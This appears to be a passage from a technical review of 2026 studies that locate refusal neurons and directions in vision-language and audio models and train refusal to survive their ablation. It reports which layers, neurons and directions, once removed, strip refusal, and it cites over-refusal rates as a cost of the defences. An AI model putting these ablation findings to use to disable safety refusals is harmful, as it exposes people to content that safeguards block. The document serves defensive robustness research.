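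Results from experiments on whole layers better match the locations of the text neurons. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) blocked different layers and found that attacks succeeded most often when they blocked layers 12–14 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and layers 16–18 in LLaVA-OneVision. Within LLaVA-OneVision's layers, disabling the MLPs had a larger effect than disabling attention. This matches Li and colleagues' finding that text neurons lie mostly in the MLP gates of middle layers. But the comparison was uneven. Fu and colleagues removed the MLPs' output entirely but only made attention uniform, so the attention blocks could still pass on an average of the earlier tokens.

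Other studies locate safety neurons in vision-language models without establishing which ones cause refusal. *SafeNeuron* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) and *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) both choose neurons by comparing activations on harmful and harmless inputs, in preparation for further training.

### How many directions does refusal use?

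Li and colleagues support their account of diffuse visual safety with a second experiment, on directions in the residual stream. They use generalised eigenvalue decomposition to find the $k$ directions that best separate harmful from safe inputs. Fu and colleagues use the same technique and write it as

$$C_m u = \lambda\, C_b u$$

where $C_m$ and $C_b$ describe how activations vary among malicious and benign inputs, $u$ is a direction, and $\lambda$ is the ratio of the two variances along it. If the variance along a direction is 9 for malicious inputs and 1 for benign ones, $\lambda$ is 9 and the direction ranks highly.

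Li and colleagues then remove the top $k$ directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ from the activation $h$ at one layer:

$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (h\cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

They count how many responses still contain a refusal phrase, and repeat the test with $k$ random directions. The table shows how far refusal fell for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percentage points. The "net" columns subtract the effect of random directions.

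| Directions removed | Text, chosen | Text, random | Text, net | Visual, chosen | Visual, random | Visual, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 33 | 11 | 22 |
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 40 | 13 | 27 |
| 20 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 37 | 15 | 22 |
| 50 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 53 | 25 | 28 |
| 100 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 43 | 16 | 27 |

Li and colleagues conclude from the "chosen" columns that text safety is concentrated in about five directions, while visual safety needs at least 50. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, neither claim follows from those columns.

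On text, removing five directions lowers refusal by only 5 points, and removing 95 more lowers it by only another 2. Most refusals remain when the curve levels off, so these directions do not account for the model's text refusal. Ablating the model's 105 text neurons lowered refusal of held-out text by 21 points, so the levelling off shows only that the direction-removal method yielded few useful directions.

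On images, removing one chosen direction lowers refusal by 25 points more than removing a random direction does. Removing 50 directions increases this net fall to only 28 points. Most of the growth in the "chosen" column also appears when the directions are random, where the fall rises from 5 to 25 points. Refusal of images in this model seems fragile, since removing many arbitrary directions weakens it, and one direction seems to matter much more than the others. Li and colleagues acknowledge the random effect but compare 5 directions with 50. That comparison shows the net fall rising from 22 to 28 points and leaves out the 25 points from a single direction.

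In the three other models with measurements for both text and images, the visual effect grew by 35, 15 and 9 points between 5 and 50 directions. Li and colleagues report no random comparison for these models. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the effect of random directions grew by 14 points over the same range, so only the 35-point growth, in Qwen3-VL-2B, is clearly larger. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking is the only model in which five text directions removed a large share of refusal (48 points), but it refused too few images for a comparison.

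The method may be a poor way to find text refusal. Fu and colleagues subtract each group's own average before they calculate the variances, so the difference between the averages, which Arditi and colleagues use as the refusal direction, does not affect their ranking. If Li and colleagues did the same, their method could overlook the refusal direction. The removal formula also works as intended only if the directions are orthogonal, which generalised eigenvectors usually are not. If the activation is exactly $v_1$, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are unit vectors with a cosine of 0.8, subtracting the activation's projections onto both leaves $-0.8\,v_2$ instead of zero. The researcher therefore has to make the directions orthogonal before applying the formula.

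A better test would compare difference-in-means directions for text and images, and use random directions that remove as much of the activation as the chosen ones. Five would not be a safe upper limit for text anyway, because *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* still finds several refusal components after ablating a direction.

### Do text and images share a refusal direction?

Studies of omni-modal models, which also accept audio and video, compare refusal directions more directly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, converted 520 harmful requests into speech, images of text and video of text without changing their content. They calculated a separate refusal direction for each form in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The cosine similarity with the plain-text direction was 0.94 for images, 0.97 for audio and 0.90 for video, and the model refused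 more than 90% of the requests in each form.

The researchers then split each request, keeping part of it as text and putting the key word in another form. Refusal dropped to about 75%. The similarity with the text direction fell to 0.73–0.86, and the average difference between harmful and harmless activations shrank to 0.45–0.72 of its length for text. They attribute 88% of the variation in refusal strength to the change in length and about 10% to the change in direction, so the refusal signal is mostly weaker and only slightly different in kind.

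*Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) also finds closely aligned refusal directions across input types in three omni-modal models, especially at the last layer. This supports a shared path to refusal, at least near the output. But models can read images of text, so results from such images do not show whether a photograph of a harmful scene activates the same direction.

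*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also compares the text refusal direction with the shift in activations caused by adding a harmless picture. Their average cosine similarity is 0.35, many times what random vectors would give. Even harmless pictures may therefore alter refusal partly by moving activations along the text refusal direction.

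### Spoken requests and the part before the language model

Li and colleagues ablate only the language model, so they cannot tell whether information about harm in a picture is lost in the vision encoder or in the module that connects it to the language model. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) examine the corresponding connection for speech. They recorded 588 harmful requests with a synthetic voice, paired each with a harmless request on the same subject, and tested five models. Their measure, the refusal margin, is a logit gap between refusing and complying openers, much like the one Liu and colleagues use.

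In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, erasing the difference-in-means direction at layer 16 of the language model lowered the margin by 7.10. Erasing the corresponding direction where audio enters the language model lowered it by 0.013, and erasing 16 directions there had at most 2% of the effect at layer 16. Setting the audio encoder's whole output to zero, however, lowered the margin by 4.7. Information that affects refusal therefore passes from the audio encoder to the language model, but not in any small set of directions that Foo and Lee tested. Similarly, finding no effect from erasing a few directions in a vision encoder would not rule out that its output affects refusal.

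A direction calculated from written requests reproduced 99% of the audio direction's effect at layer 16. The speech was a word-for-word reading of the requests, so the model may have been using an internal transcript, much as it can read text in an image. When Foo and Lee tested paraphrased requests, the effect was still 75% as large, so shared wording is not the whole explanation. The harmless examples came from templates, and when the researchers recalculated the direction with naturally worded ones, its effect shrank from 7.10 to 1.79.

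Self-repair may affect these results too. Harmful and harmless requests were almost perfectly separable at layer 8, but erasing the direction there lowered the margin by only 0.10. Erasing the directions at layers 8 to 15 together lowered it by 6.01. Later layers may restore the signal after a single erasure, but the joint result does not establish that they do, because layer 15 has a large effect by itself. Jointly erasing the directions only at layers with small individual effects would be a cleaner test.

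The refusal margin also predicted behaviour poorly in some models. Erasure lowered the margin by 5.6 to 7.7 in the four models that Foo and Lee tested on new categories of harm. But erasure turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, 49% in Voxtral, 10% in Ultravox and none in DeSTA. Ultravox started with a margin of 13.1, so a fall of 7.7 could still leave a margin of 5.4 in favour of refusal.

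## Training refusal to survive the loss of its neurons

A list of refusal neurons can also guide further training. If a model's refusal depends mostly on a few neurons, anyone with the weights can disable those neurons. Three methods from 2026 therefore train models to refuse without the parts they currently rely on. The resulting models are useful for testing search methods because their developers deliberately built in backups.

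### Silencing the current neurons

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, add a safety objective to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a user's task. At each layer, they train a linear classifier to separate 750 harmful prompts from 750 benign ones and select the 5% of neurons with the largest positive weights. They then run harmful prompts through the model twice, once normally and once with the selected neurons set to zero, and minimise

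$$L_{\text{safe}} = \mathrm{CE}(y_{\text{ref}}, p_\theta) + \mathrm{CE}(y_{\text{ref}}, p_{\text{abl}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{abl}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

$y_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed refusal sentence, and $p_\theta$ and $p_{\text{abl}}$ are the output probabilities of the intact and ablated models. The cross-entropy CE is low when a model gives the refusal sentence a high probability, so the first two terms reward refusal with and without the selected neurons. The third penalises any difference between the two outputs. Every 200 training steps, the researchers retrain the classifiers and silence the new top 5%. When the safety objective and the user's task pull the weights in conflicting directions, they pick one of the two updates at random and remove the part that conflicts with the other.

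After their safety neurons were pruned, versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B fine-tuned without the safety objective gave harmful responses to 81–89% of harmful requests, according to a judge model. The rate for the NeuronGuard versions was 2–4%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, when the requests were written in images, the rate was 99% without the objective and 2% with it.

Gao and colleagues attribute this to training under ablation, which they say moves the safety signal into other neurons. But in their Llama comparisons, rewarding refusal under ablation did not help by itself. Ordinary refusal training, with no ablation, left a harmful-response rate of 71% after pruning. Adding the second term, which rewards refusal under ablation, without the third gave 78%. The rate fell to 4% only with all three terms and the correction for conflicting updates.

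The paper also includes a mathematical guarantee, in which an attack on $s$ safety neurons succeeds with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^s$, where $\alpha$ is the chance of exploiting any one of them. With $\alpha = 0.1$, that is 88% for 20 neurons and 65% for 10. The formula counts an attack as successful if it exploits even one neuron, so it implies that adding refusal neurons would make a model easier to attack. It therefore does not describe redundancy, where neurons back each other up and an attacker has to silence all of them. The proof also treats the neurons silenced in training as unavailable to the attacker, although they are active in the released model.

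### Freezing the neurons

SafeNeuron, which Wang and colleagues developed, starts by selecting neurons that are much more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The researchers freeze the weights of these neurons, $\theta_s$, and train the remaining weights, $\theta_r$, by direct preference optimisation (DPO). In DPO, the model learns from pairs of responses to a prompt $x$, here a preferred safe response $y^+$ and a rejected unsafe one $y^-$:

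$$\min_{\theta_r}\; -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y^+) - g(y^-)\,]\big)\big], \qquad g(y) = \log p_\theta(y\mid x) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $g(y)$ is the log-probability the model assigns to a response $y$, minus the log-probability a reference model, $p_{\text{ref}}$, assigns to it. The loss falls as $g$ rises for the safe response relative to the unsafe one. The logistic function is written $\sigma$, and $\beta$ scales the difference in $g$ between the two responses.

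Freezing alone puts little pressure on the other neurons to duplicate the frozen ones. The frozen neurons still respond to harmful prompts, so the others can reduce the loss by building on that signal instead of replacing it. The algorithm in the paper's appendix also sets the frozen neurons to zero during training, which would force the others to replace them. But the main text describes the frozen neurons as preserving the safety behaviour the model has already learned, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from freezing.

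Wang and colleagues tested ten language models. For six of them, the table shows how many of 313 harmful requests received a harmful response after the researchers ablated the model's safety neurons.

| Model | Original | DPO without freezing | SafeNeuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 | 245 | 183 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 | 255 | 56 |
| Llama3-8B | 221 | 142 | 54 |
| Phi-4 | 273 | 128 | 69 |
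| Llama-3.2-3B | 176 | 22 | 20 |
| Gemma-7B | 62 | 23 | 23 |

SafeNeuron made a large difference in Qwen2.5-14B, but in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-7B, DPO without freezing did about as well. Repeating the procedure on Qwen2.5-7B, each time adding the newly found neurons to the frozen set, lowered the number of harmful responses from 183 to 169 and then 158. After three cycles, the model still gave harmful responses to about half the requests.

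The researchers also trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They tested it with harmful requests written in images, and with pornographic or violent images paired with a neutral request such as "Explain this image". The counts are again out of 313.

| Test | Training | Intact | Safety neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written requests | Original | 158 | 174 |
| Written requests | DPO without freezing | 0 | 152 |
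| Written requests | SafeNeuron | 1 | 106 |
| Unsafe images | Original | 212 | 169 |
| Unsafe images | DPO without freezing | 35 | 149 |
| Unsafe images | SafeNeuron | 6 | 148 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the safety representations depend little on whether the input is text or an image. The written requests give some support for this, although the model may just be reading the words. On unsafe images, SafeNeuron helped the intact model, but after ablation its advantage was only one response, so there is no sign that it added redundancy.

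Ablation also reduced the original model's harmful responses to unsafe images, from 212 to 169. Losing refusal neurons should have increased them. The ablation may have damaged the model's ability to describe images, in which case the other counts taken after ablation could also understate how much refusal was lost.

### Removing a growing set of directions

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, borrow a principle from safety engineering, that a system should default to denial when part of it fails. They apply it to directions in the residual stream instead of neurons, and run up to ten cycles of three steps:

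1. They use gradients to find a direction $r_k$ that causes refusal when added and stops it when removed. Each new direction must be linearly independent of the earlier ones.
2. They combine all the directions found so far into a set of perpendicular unit vectors, $Q_k$, and remove them from the residual stream at every layer and token: $h' = h - Q_kQ_k^{\top}h$.
3. They train the model to refuse harmful requests with those directions removed, and to keep answering benign requests as it did originally.

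The objective for the third step is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\Big[-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t};Q_k)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{benign}}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\theta_0}\,\|\,p_\theta)\Big]$$

where $y$ is a refusal written by the original model, $\theta_0$ denotes the original weights, and $\lambda$ is 1. The researchers remove directions only on harmful prompts.

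Keeping the earlier directions removed during training was essential. Removing all ten directions together from the trained Llama3-8B raised its harmful-response rate from 0% to 1%. In a model trained with only the newest direction removed in each cycle, removing all ten raised the rate to 97%. However, the ten directions do not correspond to ten pathways, since only five of them lowered compliance with harmless requests below 80% when added, and the last five were barely active on harmful prompts. The first model still refused with all ten removed, so something else must have sustained refusal.

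Coalson and Hong also tested robustness to neuron ablation in four models, with the scoring method that Wei and colleagues used to find safety weights. They removed varying amounts and plotted the loss of refusal against the loss of general accuracy. In three of the original models, at least 85% of responses no longer counted as refusals before accuracy had fallen by 8%. The trained models reached that level only after accuracy had fallen by about 19%. The test looked for refusal phrases at the start of each response, so it would count garbled output as lost refusal. At this level of damage, the trained models' refusal may therefore have been more robust than the figures suggest.

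### What the robustness costs

NeuronGuard lowered accuracy on the fine-tuning tasks by 1 to 7 percentage points compared with using no defence. Gao and colleagues do not report testing for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, and their safety loss has no term that discourages it. They use the benign prompts only to train the classifiers. A model that classified film reviews correctly and refused everything else could score almost perfectly on both accuracy and safety.

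SafeNeuron lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 73.6% to 71.0% after one cycle and 69.0% after three, while DPO without freezing raised it to 78.0%. To limit over-refusal, Wang and colleagues used general examples, not safety-related ones, for 70% of the preference data. They infer from ability tests that this worked, but those tests were not designed to include harmless questions that sound dangerous.

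Coalson and Hong tested harmless questions that sound harmful, using 50 prompts from the XSTest benchmark. Average compliance across their five main models fell from 92% to 80%. Compliance fell from 72% to 46% in Llama2-7B and from 100% to 76% in Gemma2-9B, but rose slightly in Qwen2.5-14B. Their overall compliance figure of 88.5% understates the over-refusal because it also includes ordinary instructions. The training data contained 200 other XSTest prompts, so over-refusal could be worse on questions less like those in training. General accuracy fell by less than one point in every model.

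### Testing with an old list or a new one

Testing the model with the same neurons silenced as in training can show that it learned to refuse without them. To find out whether refusal has become widely distributed or has moved to another small set of neurons, the researcher has to search the trained model again.

When Coalson and Hong removed the ten training directions from the trained Llama3-8B, it gave harmful responses to only 1% of requests. They also used the same gradient method to find a new direction in the trained model, and removing that direction alone produced harmful responses to 17%. Testing only the old directions would have made the trained model look almost invulnerable, although 17% is still far below the original model's 93%. In Gemma2-9B, removing a newly found direction had no effect.

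Gao and colleagues also repeated the search over five rounds, retraining their classifiers on the ablated model in each round. The NeuronGuard version of Llama then had a harmful-response rate of 9%, compared with 4% in the earlier pruning test. For a SafeNeuron version, the rates were 42% and 22%. The extra rounds may not be the only reason for the higher rates, because the two tests also selected neurons differently. In the undefended model, the rate was lower in the five-round test (83%) than in the earlier one (89%).

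Wang and colleagues are less clear about which neurons they ablated. They count 3,717 safety neurons in the original Qwen2.5-7B and 4,848 after one cycle, which suggests they searched again, but they do not state whether they used the new list for the ablation. If they used the old list, the 183 harmful responses show that the other neurons had not learned to replace the frozen set. If they used a new list, the responses could instead mean that refusal had moved to neurons the search could still find.

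The choice of neuron list may also explain why the two groups' results differ. Wang and colleagues' 183 responses amount to 58%, while Gao and colleagues report only 21% for SafeNeuron in the same model, with the same benchmark and judge. Gao and colleagues selected the neurons by another method and fine-tuned the model on a separate task, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without knowing both the selection method and the fine-tuning task.

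A low harmful-response rate after pruning could also reflect damage to the model rather than refusal. If each of the five rounds removed 5% of the neurons, as in training, the model would have lost more than a fifth of them. With that much damage, it might write nonsense, which a judge would probably not count as harmful. Gao and colleagues do not report separate ability scores for the pruned models, so some of the apparent robustness could be due to this damage.

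### A count for one checkpoint

A count of refusal neurons describes one checkpoint (a saved set of weights), not a model family. After three cycles of SafeNeuron, Wang and colleagues counted 5,218 safety neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, 40% more than before, although its architecture had not changed.

Other training methods can also move refusal. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) masks the main refusal neurons and applies dropout to the contributions of the rest, scaling up the contributions that remain. If dropout removes half the contributions, one neuron contributing 6 logits supplies either 0 or 12, while six neurons contributing 1 each usually supply about 6 in total. The loss penalises a shortfall more than it rewards an equal surplus, so it favours spreading refusal across neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, searches after successive rounds of pruning found different sets of compensating neurons.

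A researcher can test whether the choice of neurons matters in this kind of training by repeating it with random neurons. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), which prunes safety neurons gradually during fine-tuning, includes this control. Pruning random neurons gave almost the same results as pruning none, while pruning the safety neurons made the model more robust. Neither NeuronGuard nor SafeNeuron reports this control.

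Researchers who stop searching after finding one set of refusal neurons can underestimate or overestimate the robustness of a redundantly trained model. Suppose either of two groups of neurons can sustain refusal, but the first supplies most of the signal in the intact model. A researcher who measures only the first group's contribution will think the model is fragile, because a small group seems to carry its refusal. If the researcher instead ablates that group and sees no change, they will think the model is robust, although a second search might find the other group and make it possible to end refusal by ablating both.

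NeuronGuard could also keep an ablation-based search from finding its first neuron. The third term of its loss trains the model to give the same output with and without the selected neurons. This is the case of a perfect backup, in which Li and colleagues' search might confirm no neurons in any round. Gao and colleagues' classifiers can still select neurons in such a model because the classifiers rely on activations. If a model may have been trained this way, a researcher should also ablate groups of candidates chosen by activation, even if no candidate has an effect alone.
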